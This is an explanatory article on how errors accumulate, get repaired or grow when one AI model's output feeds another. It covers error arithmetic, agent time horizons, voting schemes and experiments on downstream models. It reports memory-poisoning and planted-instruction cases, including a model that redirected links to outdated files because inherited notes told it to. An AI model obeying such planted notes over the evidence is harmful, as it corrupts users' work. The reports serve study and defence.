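# How errors build up when one AI model's output becomes another's input

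## Chains of AI models in everyday work

A chain of AI models, or *pipeline*, is a sequence in which each model's output becomes the next model's input. For example, one model transcribes a meeting, a second summarises the transcript and a third writes the follow-up email. Most of these models are large language models, which are neural networks that developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next word. This training enables them to summarise, translate, answer questions and write computer code. Each model's turn is a *stage*, which consists of an input, an instruction and an output. Passing an output to the next stage is a *handoff*. Stages before the one under discussion are *upstream* of it, and later stages are *downstream*.

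When a language model in a chain makes a mistake, the next model works from a text that contains it. What happens to the mistake then depends on the models, their instructions and how much of the original material they receive with the text.

### A sales call in four stages

For example, a company that sells office furniture might link four models to turn a recorded phone call into a written offer and a row in a spreadsheet. A customer calls and asks for fifteen desks at €400 each, but the speech recognition model writes "fifty" instead of "fifteen".

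| Stage | Input | Instruction | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcription | Recording of the call | Write down the conversation | "... we would need fifty desks ..." |
| Summary | Transcript | Summarise the customer's request | Customer wants 50 desks at €400 each |
| Offer | Summary | Write an offer in the company's usual form | Offer for 50 desks, total €20,000 |
| Spreadsheet | Offer | Enter quantity, unit price and total | 50; 400; 20,000 |

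The correct total is €6,000. The last three models still followed their instructions exactly, but each received only its own instruction and the output in the row above. Only the speech model received the recording, and in its transcript "fifty" looks like any other word, even if the model rated "fifteen" almost as likely. A developer can pass on more, such as the transcript along with the summary. But longer inputs cost more, and a summary is usually meant to replace the transcript in the next model's input.

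*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar accident at an invented manufacturing company. A forecasting system misreads "10.5K units" in a bar chart as "105K units". The purchasing system then orders material for 105,000 units and pays extra for fast delivery. In the paper's account, the later systems typically accept such an input without checking it. Only experiments can show whether real models do this, and how often.

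### What can happen to the error

The error in the table is *inherited*, meaning that every stage copies it faithfully. The transcript, summary, offer and spreadsheet all contain the figure fifty, and a manager who compares them may take the match for confirmation, although all four figures come from a single word. If errors were only ever inherited, the chance of a correct result would be the product of the stages' separate success rates, and every stage that could err would make the chain less reliable.

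A later stage can also repair the error. Suppose the customer added that each of the firm's fifteen employees would get a desk, and the speech model transcribed that sentence correctly. The transcript now contradicts itself, and the summarising model may correct the number to fifteen. To do so, it needs a clue such as a second mention, a total that does not add up or a customer record with the size of the firm. The summary will probably omit the remark about employees, so the offer stage will not have that clue.

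An error can also change form. The summary might mention that the customer is planning a large order but leave out the number. The offer then includes a request to confirm the quantity, but it already applies the ten per cent discount that the company reserves for large orders. The wrong number, "fifty", no longer appears in any later output, so a person who searches for it will find nothing, and a researcher who counted errors this way would record this one as repaired.

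Finally, a later model can add a *new error*. The model that writes the offer may promise delivery within two weeks, although nobody on the phone mentioned a date. This is a hallucination, a fluent statement that the model's sources or the facts do not support. The promise would have been just as wrong if the transcript had contained the correct "fifteen". The discount, by contrast, follows from the wrong quantity, so correcting the transcript and rerunning the later stages will normally remove it, but the delivery promise may well come back. All of this can happen within one chain, and a wrong offer does not by itself show which stage needs fixing.

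### Software, agents and people as links

The furniture company's chain is what developers call a workflow, which is software that calls several models in a fixed order. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that run AI systems for real users for *Measuring Agents in Production*, and 16 of them had set the order of tasks in advance. One such system helps clinicians get approval from insurers. It always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. The model can vary how it does each task to some extent, but it can't change the order. Other teams in the study had pipelines of more than 20 subtasks.

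An *agent* is a language model that takes actions with tools over several steps, such as searching a database, running code or sending a message, and chooses each step based on the result of the last. When several agents work together, one often acts as an *orchestrator*, which splits up a task, assigns the parts to other agents and combines what they return. Handoffs then run in both directions, because the orchestrator's instructions are also model output. As Reid and colleagues point out, the agents that receive the parts generally cannot see the whole task. For example, an agent told to check whether fifty desks are in stock does not have the transcript, so it cannot see that there are fifteen employees. *PARIS* (2026), a paper on automated reviews of scientific literature, cites a large system called LUMEN, in which 11 agents work through six phases of a review at a median cost of US$22.65.

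In the simplest chain, a person copies text from one AI service into another. Pyo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *One Is Not Enough*, asked ten regular users of at least two AI services to keep a diary for four days and collected 129 entries. One participant, a software developer, worked out the ideas for an essay in ChatGPT and then put the text into Claude for polishing. A designer pasted ChatGPT's answers into Gemini, asked for supporting evidence, and then took that evidence back to ChatGPT to ask whether it was correct. The participants were all in their twenties, and six of the ten were graduate students in technical or design subjects, so the study gives little evidence of how common these habits are.

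Each chat in these services is a separate session. Pyo and colleagues report that participants who changed models in the middle of a task lost the context they had built up and had to restate their goals and constraints. Anything the person forgets to repeat is missing from the next stage. But a salesperson who carries the summary from one chatbot to another may still remember that the customer said fifteen. Software that forwards the text doesn't have that information unless its developers supply it.

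### Why people mix models

One reason to combine models is cost. Half the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed used several models, and one of them sent simple subtasks to smaller models and reserved the powerful ones for complex reasoning. Another reason is that models have different abilities. Voice services need a speech model as well as a language model, and some scientific teams paired a chemistry model with a general one. Language models also differ in what they do well. *X-MAS* (2025) tested 27 of them, both generalists and specialists, on five common agent functions across five subject areas. It then assigned different models to the roles in four existing multi-agent designs that had each used a single model. Performance improved, although the designs stayed the same.

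People use several models partly because of the limitations of individual ones. A team in the study by Pan and colleagues kept old models running beside new ones because an upgrade could break instructions and tests that developers had tailored to the old model's behaviour. *Making Generative AI Workable at Work* (2026), a study of small businesses in Kenya and Nigeria, quotes a user who avoided an early version of ChatGPT for current information because its data ended around September 2021, and used Bing Chat or Google instead. Participants in that study also compared answers from several tools before acting on one, but still had to judge for themselves which to believe.

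Larger organisations may have chains that nobody decided to build. Departments buy or develop their own AI systems, and then the departments have to work together. Reid and colleagues give the example of hiring a new employee, where a personnel agent must coordinate with an IT agent that grants access and a finance agent that sets up the payroll. The furniture company might have got its transcription with the telephone system and its spreadsheet assistant with the office software, from two vendors who have never tested their products together. F5's *2026 State of Application Strategy Report* (2026), a survey by a company that sells software for delivering and securing applications, asked for the main reasons for using different model families. Respondents cited compatibility, availability, cost and compliance, while only 5% named user preference.

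### How common chains are

Official statistics count the parts of such a chain separately. In 2025, 20% of EU businesses with ten or more employees used AI, according to Eurostat figures in The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies*. The share was 11.8% for analysing written language, 8.8% for generating written or spoken language and 7.2% for converting speech into a machine-readable form. The furniture company combines these uses, but the percentages do not show how many businesses connect one to another.

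Surveys that do ask about connections come mostly from companies with something to sell, and they disagree widely. The highest figures come from large or technically advanced firms:

- F5 found that 52% of organisations were chaining or orchestrating several models. It surveyed more than 1,100 IT decision makers, three-quarters of them from organisations with annual revenues between $1 billion and $10 billion, and cloud and technology firms made up 45% of the sample. F5's notion of orchestration also includes routing, where software picks one of several models for a request and no model need receive another's output.
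- Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* (2025), a survey of more than 500 technical leaders by the maker of Claude and a research firm, reports that 57% of organisations deployed agents for work in several stages, and that 16% ran processes across several teams. One model can carry out all the stages of such a process.
- Pan and colleagues, the only academic group of the three, found that 59% of deployed agent systems coordinated more than one model. The figure rests on 22 systems, so it amounts to 13 of them, and the researchers themselves advise against treating their numbers as fixed estimates of prevalence.

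By contrast, *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026*, from the search software vendor Lucidworks, reports that most organisations use a single model and only 2% have deployed more than one agent. McKinsey's survey of May and June 2026, which had 1,719 responses from 97 countries, also suggests limited use. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that 12% of McKinsey's respondents were scaling agents in IT and 3% in manufacturing. Part of the gap between F5's and McKinsey's figures comes from their definitions. F5 would count a fixed workflow with four language models, but McKinsey would not, because it doesn't define such a workflow as containing an agent.

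Many organisations and individuals have several models at hand. Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026), which draws on usage data from the company's own platform, found that 78% of companies used two or more model families. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026) reports a survey of 170 active chatbot users, of whom 82.4% had used at least two services in the previous six months and 52.9% at least three. The respondents came largely from technology forums, and using two chatbots does not necessarily mean pasting output from one into the other. It is fair to conclude that chains are ordinary practice in large, technically minded firms, but there is no reliable percentage for the economy as a whole.

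### Different models, or one model many times

An agent that works alone through forty steps can pass errors to itself, much as a chain of models does, because what it writes at step three becomes part of its input at step four. But a single agent usually keeps a record of its earlier steps in its input, as far as space allows, so the transcript of the sales call may still be there at step forty. In a chain of separate models, the transcript is often gone after the second handoff. The single agent is at a disadvantage when checking its own work, though, because whatever led it into a mistake is still present when it looks for the mistake.

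A common hybrid of these two cases uses several copies of one model with different instructions. *Understanding Multi-Agent Reasoning with Large Language Models for Cartoon VQA* (2026) mentions a well-known example, CAMEL, in which two instances of GPT-3.5-turbo play an assistant and a user. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) calls such systems homogeneous because all the agents have practically the same abilities. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) observes that most research frameworks are homogeneous, and its experiments show that a single agent in one long conversation can match their performance. The copies pass text to each other as different models would, but they do not bring different knowledge to the task, and Reid and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models tend to fail on the same inputs.

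Mixed systems exist in practice. *A Practical Guide for Designing, Developing, and Deploying Production-Grade Agentic AI Workflows* (2025) explains how to build workflows that combine OpenAI, Gemini, Llama and Anthropic models. However, much of the experimental evidence on how errors spread comes from one model working through many steps, or from several copies of one model, and not all of it applies to mixed chains. Findings about lost information should apply fairly generally, because if a summary omits the fifteen employees, they are missing for whichever model comes next. Findings about repair apply less well, because a different model may catch an error that a copy of the first would miss, or may spoil something that the copy would have left alone.

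## The arithmetic of errors along a chain

Suppose each stage in a chain does its job correctly with probability p when its input is correct. Two stages then produce a correct result with probability p × p, and n stages with probability pⁿ. If each stage is right 95% of the time, which looks reliable on its own, a chain of ten stages produces a correct result with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so about four in ten results are wrong.

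By the same formula, a chain fails about half the time at 14 stages if each stage is 95% accurate, at 69 stages if each is 99% accurate, and at 693 if each is 99.9% accurate. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this calculation in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that small gains in accuracy per step, which look unimpressive on short tests, can greatly increase the length of the tasks a model can complete.

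Engineers call the product rule Lusser's law. According to MacTutor's *A brief history of reliability*, the first ten German V-1 missiles of the Second World War reportedly all failed, despite attempts to use high-quality parts. The mathematician Robert Lusser, who consulted on the problem, worked out that if a system needs every component to function, its reliability is the product of the components' reliabilities.

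The rule assumes that errors at different stages are independent, that every error ruins the result, and that no later stage repairs anything. These assumptions fit missiles better than language models, because a valve cannot fix the pump before it, but a summarising model may correct a misheard number. Some errors also do no damage, such as a misspelt name that the summary leaves out.

*Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses the product of the success rates for each step as a baseline. In its example, a coding agent completes each of four repairs 80% of the time when it does them separately. Multiplying those rates predicts that it will complete all four in 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of attempts. If it manages only 10%, something beyond ordinary accumulation is lowering the rate, perhaps earlier edits that damaged the code. If it manages more than 41%, it may be recovering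 from some of its mistakes.

### Adding repair and harm

Two numbers are enough to add repair to the calculation. The *repair rate* r is the probability that a stage turns a wrong input into a right output, and the *harm rate* h is the probability that it turns a right input into a wrong output. If c is the share of correct outputs at one stage, the share at the next stage is

c(1 − h) + (1 − c)r

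The first term counts the correct inputs that stay correct, and the second counts the wrong inputs that the stage repairs. Without repair, the formula reduces to the product rule with p = 1 − h.

The table shows three chains of five stages. In each chain, the first stage is right 90% of the time, and the other four stages share one harm rate and one repair rate.

| Harm rate | Repair rate | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 | Stage 5 | Long-run level |
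|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.900 | 0.855 | 0.812 | 0.772 | 0.733 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.900 | 0.885 | 0.875 | 0.869 | 0.865 | 0.857 |
| 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.900 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 0.964 | 0.966 | 0.968 |

The chain without repair ends at 0.73, the chain with a repair rate of 0.30 ends at 0.86, and the third chain rises to 0.97. The *amplification factor* is the error at the end divided by the error at the start, and it is about 2.7, 1.4 and 0.3 for the three chains. All three have five stages, so length alone does not determine whether errors grow.

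At the long-run level, a stage repairs as many items as it spoils, so ch = (1 − c)r, which gives c = r/(r + h). Each stage multiplies the distance from this level by 1 − r − h, so the second chain loses less accuracy at each successive stage. The level does not depend on the starting accuracy. If the second chain had started at 0.70 instead of 0.90, the same stages would have raised it to 0.83.

A stage that improves the drafts of a weak model can therefore spoil those of a strong one. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, shows that a stage yields a net gain only if its repair rate is more than c/(1 − c) times its harm rate, where c is the share of inputs that are already correct. That multiple is 3 when 75% of the inputs are correct and 19 when 95% are. At 95%, a stage that spoils more than about 5% of correct inputs does net damage even if it repairs every error. *When Should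 LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) calls this a base-rate effect and considers it especially relevant to reasoning models, which already answer most questions correctly.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived the same formula for a model that repeatedly revises its own answer, receiving only the latest version each time. They estimated the two rates from one round of revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions were close to the measured accuracy across eight models and eight datasets. When they changed the starting accuracy, the final accuracy still converged to the same value.

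Yang and colleagues tested the formula under favourable conditions, because every round repeated the same task with the same model. In the furniture company's chain, transcribing, summarising and writing an offer each have their own repair and harm rates. One can still apply the formula stage by stage, but the chain does not move towards a single level.

*Deep Self-Evolving Reasoning* (2025) derives the same long-run level and concludes from it that enough rounds will make most solutions correct if repair is more likely than harm. But that majority can be slim. With a repair rate of 0.11 and a harm rate of 0.10, the long-run level is only 52%.

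### Why average accuracy can mislead

Suppose that half of the furniture company's calls are clear and the other half are noisy and complicated. Each of five stages handles every clear call correctly and 80% of the difficult ones. The average accuracy per stage is 90%, so the product rule predicts 0.9⁵, or 59% correct offers. But all the clear calls succeed, along with 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the difficult ones, so the true figure is 66%. With ten stages, the rule predicts 35% and the true figure is 55%.

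The prediction is too low because the errors fall repeatedly on the same calls, and a second error on a call doesn't add to the number of wrong calls. The size of the gap depends on how much the errors overlap. Ten stages that are each right 95% of the time could leave anywhere from 50% of items correct, if no two stages ever fail on the same item, to 95%, if they always fail on the same items. The product rule's figure of 60% assumes independent errors.

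Even the correct average of 66% is of limited use to the company, because an offer from a clear call is safe while an offer from a difficult call is wrong two times in three. Peng and colleagues recommend calculating the prediction for each task separately before averaging.

Average repair rates can also mislead because later checks receive a larger share of hard-to-fix errors. If a check fixes 60% of obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, and the two kinds are equally common, it repairs 30% of all errors. A second, identical check receives mostly subtle errors and repairs only 17% of them all, obvious and subtle combined. A third repairs 8% of what then remains. Using 0.30 in the formula for all three checks would therefore overestimate how many errors the chain repairs.

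Reitich tested how much such differences matter, using arithmetic problems with one to five levels of nested operations. In one of the tests, a Mistral model re-solved each problem after receiving a worked solution from Llama 3.2. Repair and harm rates measured on a sample of mixed levels predicted accuracy on a new sample with the same mix, with an average error of 0.8 percentage points. When the new sample contained problems of only one level, the average error rose to 7.1 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced that error to 3.8 points.

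Reitich then added a second stage, in which a Qwen model checked the answers and replaced those it judged wrong. For the most deeply nested problems, a prediction that combined the two stages' average rates was 10.7 points too high, and one that used separate rates was still off by 6.2 points. A developer who tests a chain on a typical mix of inputs may therefore predict its performance poorly when the inputs are unusually hard.

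### A half-life for AI agents

The best-known evidence on whether real models follow the product rule comes from agents that work alone on long tasks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured each task's length by how long a human takes to complete it. It then estimated the task length at which each agent succeeds half the time, called the agent's 50% time horizon.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) showed that a simple model fits these data about as well as METR's own curve. In this model, an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute the task would take a human. Its success rate therefore falls exponentially as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon is its half-life. Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent that completes half of its one-hour tasks completes a quarter of its two-hour tasks.

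This is the product rule applied to minutes instead of stages. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one subtask fails the whole task, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. Ord also noted that METR's tasks were scored automatically and involved no other agents, so the results may not carry over to other kinds of work.

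A constant failure rate also implies that the horizon for 80% success should be about a third of the 50% horizon. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data at the time, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) reports that models' 80% horizons are four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. The agents thus failed on short tasks more often than a constant failure rate would imply.

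Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate after another researcher fitted a more flexible curve to the data. That curve has a parameter k, which is 1 if the failure rate is constant and below 1 if it falls as the task goes on. The estimates were around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. With k at 0.6, the horizon for 99% success is less than a thousandth of the 50% horizon, compared with a seventieth under a constant rate. Ord calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", because two curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of 20.

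A falling failure rate could mean that agents become more reliable once they are well into a task, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same pattern, as Ord had pointed out in a footnote to the first paper. In the furniture company's case, 90% of calls go right at the first stage. Of the calls that are still correct after four stages, 94% go right at the fifth. The rate rises because many of the difficult calls have already failed, even though no call has become easier.

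Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that success curves like METR's cannot show whether the failure rate falls within a task, because a curve that seems to show a fall is also compatible with a constant or even rising rate within every task. METR ran many tasks several times, which gives more information, since runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together if difficulty varies between tasks. Zhao found no evidence in these repeated runs that failure rates fall within a task, and for some of the strongest models the estimates pointed to a rise. This reading assumes that the first hour of a long task is no harder than a task that takes one hour in total, and in experiments described below, Zhao found a similar assumption to be false.

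### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested directly whether accuracy per step stays constant. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number attached, and asked them to keep a running total as new words came in. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but within 15 turns even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, got the whole sequence right less than half the time. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per step would have stayed above half for 68 turns.

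To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many of these were wrong. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so the length of the input alone reduced accuracy somewhat. The more errors the history contained, the further accuracy fell. A model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its input contains its own earlier mistakes, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. Larger models lost less accuracy to length but were still susceptible to the errors. Because of self-conditioning, errors are not independent, and long chains perform worse than the product rule predicts.

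Qwen3 models that wrote out their reasoning before answering did not become more error-prone after earlier mistakes, even when every earlier answer was wrong. In models that did not write out their reasoning, deleting the earlier turns reduced this effect. A chain of separate models often drops those turns automatically, but this also removes clues that a later stage might need to repair an error.

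*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) found that agents succeeded less often as tasks grew from 2 to 32 dependent steps, and that success fell faster when the researchers compressed the agents' context. Padding the context with extra text lowered success but hardly changed the rate of decline. The paper concludes that the number of dependent steps drives the decline, and warns against cutting the context to save money. This is compatible with the results of Sinha and colleagues, since a model keeping a running sum needs only the latest total, whereas an agent making a series of decisions may need details of an earlier one that a cut could remove.

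Software agents also leave their errors in the files they edit. Peng and colleagues cite ChainSWE, a benchmark with 304 programming issues arranged in 100 chains. Agents solved 58.9% of the issues when each one started from correct code, but only 36.5% when they continued from their own earlier changes. Of 663 failures on later issues, 318 were on issues that the same systems could solve when starting from correct code.

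Steps that a model can do become harder when they are part of a longer task. Zhao had Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched on, calculate a series of numbers, each from the one before. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions, although these added only 144 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes). A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop on a longer version of the task. So reasoning may protect a model from its earlier errors, but its accuracy can still fall as the task gets longer.

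Zhao also gave Qwen3-8B steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct result of step 24. The failure rate returned to the level of the short task. This supports splitting long work into stages, but only if the value passed between stages is correct.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) took this splitting to the extreme with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. At one error per thousand moves, the product rule gives practically no chance of finishing.

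The researchers gave each move to a separate call of a small model, GPT-4.1 mini. Each call received the general strategy, the previous move and the current position, and returned the next move and the new position. The system sampled several answers for every move and accepted one only when it had three more votes than any other. It discarded answers that were too long or had the wrong format, because these were more often wrong. The system solved the whole puzzle without a mistake.

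Voting does not repair errors from earlier moves. It lowers the harm rate so far that almost none occur. If an answer is right with probability p and competes with a single wrong alternative, a lead of k votes picks the right one with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With one error per thousand answers and a required lead of k = 3 votes, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, which gives roughly a 99.9% chance of completing the puzzle. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so reliability remains practical even in very long chains.

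Taking the vote at every step matters because two long answers rarely agree in every detail. Sinha and colleagues had tried majority voting on answers that covered many steps at once, and it helped only slightly. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the cost of their method rises exponentially with the number of steps per vote. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) sampled each basic operation repeatedly to run MD5, a checksum calculation in which every intermediate value must be exact, through a 196-step record.

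The method needs p to be above one half in this simple case, and it needs errors that differ between samples. In a trial on 10,000 moves, two runs of the model never failed on the same move. But in the full puzzle, some moves were much harder than others for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. If all samples tend towards the same wrong answer, more votes do not help. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) gives a formula for the error that remains in a very large committee. If each agent is wrong 10% of the time and the correlation between them is 0.5 on the paper's scale, the majority is still wrong about 3.5% of the time, however many agents vote.

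The Towers of Hanoi also suit voting unusually well, because every move has one correct answer and software can tell whether two answers match. Two good summaries of a sales call will hardly ever match word for word, so a developer would need another model to judge whether they agree. Voting on summaries also probably won't correct an error in the transcript. If the transcript wrongly says "fifty desks", a hundred summaries of it will probably agree on fifty.

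## How a model treats a wrong input

A later model may copy the figure of fifty desks or correct it, depending on what other information it has, such as other documents, its instructions and what it learned in training.

### Why a model accepts a false statement

Often the model has nothing to compare the statement with, like the model that writes the offer in the furniture company's chain. *MemDoctor* (2026) planted wrong values in the stored notes an agent uses to answer questions about a long dialogue. The agent then failed 43 percentage points more often than after control edits, and 97% of the wrong answers cited the altered note as evidence. The harm an error did depended on whether the agent had other evidence.

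Instructions also affect whether a model accepts a wrong input. A developer who tells a model to write an offer based on the summary is also telling it to trust the summary. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) measured the effect of such wording with 3,629 questions about news events, each paired with a passage that supported a made-up answer. On events from before its training data ended, OpenAI's o4-mini gave the made-up answer 34% of the time when it was free to prefer its own knowledge, and 87% when the instructions told it to check that the passage was trustworthy and then answer from it. For GPT-5.1, the rate rose from 43% to 75%. A well-written false passage can pass this check because the instructions asked only whether the passage was relevant, sufficient and consistent.

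A different instruction, which warned that the passage might be misleading and gave the model's own knowledge priority, worked much better. It restored between 82.5% and 98.9% of the correct answers that the checking instruction had displaced, depending on the model, and hardly changed accuracy on true passages. But on events from after its training data ended, o4-mini still gave the made-up answer 75% of the time. The models in the furniture company's chain are always in this position, because their training data doesn't include how many desks this customer wants.

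A wrong word in a fluent text looks like any other, so a model can detect it only from its content. *Task Matters* (2025) found that models rely more on what they learned in training when a passage is less plausible, even if they are told to use only the passage. On such tasks, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage contradicted its knowledge in an implausible way than when there was no contradiction. A model might therefore question an order for 5,000 desks but accept one for fifty. For the same reason, a stage can wrongly change an order that is unusual but genuine, which raises the stage's harm rate.

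### Following an error against the evidence

A model sometimes follows an error in the previous model's output even when the developer also gives it the original documents. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a single handoff, in which an upstream model drafted an answer and a downstream model, given all the necessary evidence, wrote the final one. The study tested five downstream models with and without the draft, on five sets of questions and database tasks.

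The downstream models got 2,667 items right without the draft, but 297 of these (11.1%) wrong when they had it. The share reached 32% for the worst combination of model and task. In the reversals where the researchers could check the draft, it was wrong nine times out of ten. In 77 of the 82 reversals they examined closely, the downstream model had copied the draft's specific wrong answer. Drafts also corrected some answers that would otherwise have been wrong. These gains nearly cancelled the losses, so on average a draft added almost nothing for a model that already had the evidence.

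Several obvious remedies had little effect. On the question set with enough data to tell, neither labelling the draft as unverified tool output nor instructing the model to put the evidence first made a difference. Letting the downstream model answer before it saw the draft did not prevent the harm. When models wrote out their reasoning, they often cited the right evidence and then adopted the wrong answer. Pointing to the exact location of the error helped most, but someone or something must already have found the error.

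The main model in these experiments was the older GPT-4o-mini, but newer models can behave the same way. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes a case in which GPT-5.6-Sol was reorganising an archive. Its inherited notes falsely stated that it had earlier approved wrong file locations, and included an instruction to point the links to an older folder if in doubt. The model read both sets of files and found that the older folder held outdated copies, but still redirected all six links there, in two different coding tools. This single case cannot show how often such errors happen.

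Wrong answers may be more persuasive than right ones. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, had four small open models answer multiple-choice questions, then showed them the answers of six invented colleagues. When the colleagues disagreed, the models abandoned 15.6% of their correct answers. When all six gave the same wrong answer, this rose to 62.9%. When all six gave the right answer, the share of wrong answers that the models corrected rose less, from 32.7% to 51.5%. The comparison is somewhat uneven because the questions a model first got wrong are probably harder. When all six colleagues were wrong, Qwen2.5-7B abandoned 95.5% of its correct answers, while Gemma-2-9B abandoned only 18.4%.

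### Why a model corrects one

A model can correct a false statement if it learned the fact in training, as in the experiment by Lai and Huang, or if its input contains a contradiction. Some of the drafts that Gong and colleagues studied contained one, because the model Kimi K2.6 had looked up the right facts and then drawn the wrong conclusion from them. These wrong drafts lowered the downstream model's score by 22.8 points on 18 questions it could solve alone, but raised its score by 19.1 points on 69 questions it could not. The researchers examined 22 items where a wrong draft had helped, and in 86% of them the correct answer appeared somewhere in the draft's reasoning. The next model doesn't receive these clues if the chain passes on only the conclusion.

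The handoff itself may also help. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) placed identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own answer. For example, a model corrected a user who wrote that 1 + 1 is 3, but did not correct the same statement when it appeared in its own answer. Across 14 models that do not reason at length before answering, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's own answer. A handoff turns one model's output into another's outside input, so even a second copy of the same model may notice an error the first would have left.

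That advantage was much smaller for errors that models had actually made. Tsui found that models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of their own earlier mistakes when they received them as outside input. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the rest. A model with different training could catch more of them, so a chain of different models has a better chance of repairing errors.

### Scores that fell along the chain

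In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) tested such a chain with GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3-70B. They ran 250 two-stage and 250 three-stage chains on ten topics, including photosynthesis, vaccines and the Roman Empire. Each later model received the original prompt and all earlier answers, then wrote its own version. The models themselves produced the errors in these runs.

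To score the 1,250 answers, the researchers split each into single claims. They compared the claims with a list of reference facts and had a language model judge whether each claim was supported. The result is a hallucination score between 0 and 1, where lower is better. The score is not the percentage of false claims, because a true claim that resembles several reference facts also scores above zero.

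In the three-stage chains, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272, an amplification factor of 0.644. In the two-stage chains, it fell from 0.413 to 0.345, a factor of 0.837. Factual accuracy, measured separately as agreement with the reference facts, fell from 0.789 to 0.769 over three stages and from 0.795 to 0.790 over two.

To see why the two measures moved differently, the researchers matched the claims in each answer with those in the next version:

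| What happened to the claim | First handoff | Second handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected | 31.8% | 38.6% |
| Weakened, so that it was less wrong | 18.5% | 20.4% |
| False and kept | 24.7% | 17.9% |
| Made worse | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| Deleted | 10.6% | 12.1% |
| True, but distorted or needlessly removed | 3.4% | 4.1% |
| Changed into a different claim | 2.1% | 1.3% |

Corrections were the most common outcome, and claims rarely got worse. Counting only full corrections, the repair rate over both handoffs was about 37% to 42%, depending on whether the deleted claims were false. The harm rate cannot be calculated because the table has no row for true claims that stayed true. Part of the fall in the hallucination score came from deleting claims, which may also have removed information the reader needed. Such omissions probably explain some of the loss in factual accuracy.

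A single model that could look up documents was more accurate than the three-stage chain. Jamshidi and colleagues give its factual accuracy as 0.815 in one table and 0.798 in another, compared with 0.769 for the chain. The single model's hallucination score was higher than the chain's, at 0.352 or 0.333.

The hallucination score also depends heavily on how it is calculated. When the researchers removed parts of the scoring procedure one at a time, the final score rose from 0.272 to between 0.301 and 0.338, even though these parts only measure the text. The paper also lists chains of five and seven stages and runs with planted errors in its set-up, but reports no results for them. It therefore doesn't show whether the score would keep falling after the third stage, or whether these chains would repair a planted error.

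### Was it the stage or the model?

The paper ranks LLaMA-3-70B, the oldest of the three models, as the most reliable, with an average hallucination score of 0.272413. The final stage of the three-stage chains has the same average, and GPT-5.3's average of 0.417564 equals the mean of the two first-stage scores. These figures are consistent with GPT-5.3 always writing first, DeepSeek-V3 second and LLaMA third. In that case, the models wrote 500, 500 and 250 answers respectively, and weighting their averages by those counts reproduces the overall average of 0.360914.

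The scores may therefore have fallen because later stages repair errors, or because LLaMA's answers score lower than GPT-5.3's at any position in the chain. Comparing the chain with a single model does not show which explanation is right, because the scores of the paper's single-model baseline match those of GPT-5.3's first drafts, and the paper does not report LLaMA's scores when it answered alone.

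A smaller analysis in the same paper helps more. It tried the three models in all six possible orders:

| Order | Final hallucination score | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3, LLaMA | 0.263 | 0.772 |
| DeepSeek-V3, GPT-5.3, LLaMA | 0.271 | 0.769 |
| GPT-5.3, LLaMA, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.286 | 0.776 |
| LLaMA, GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 | 0.304 | 0.781 |
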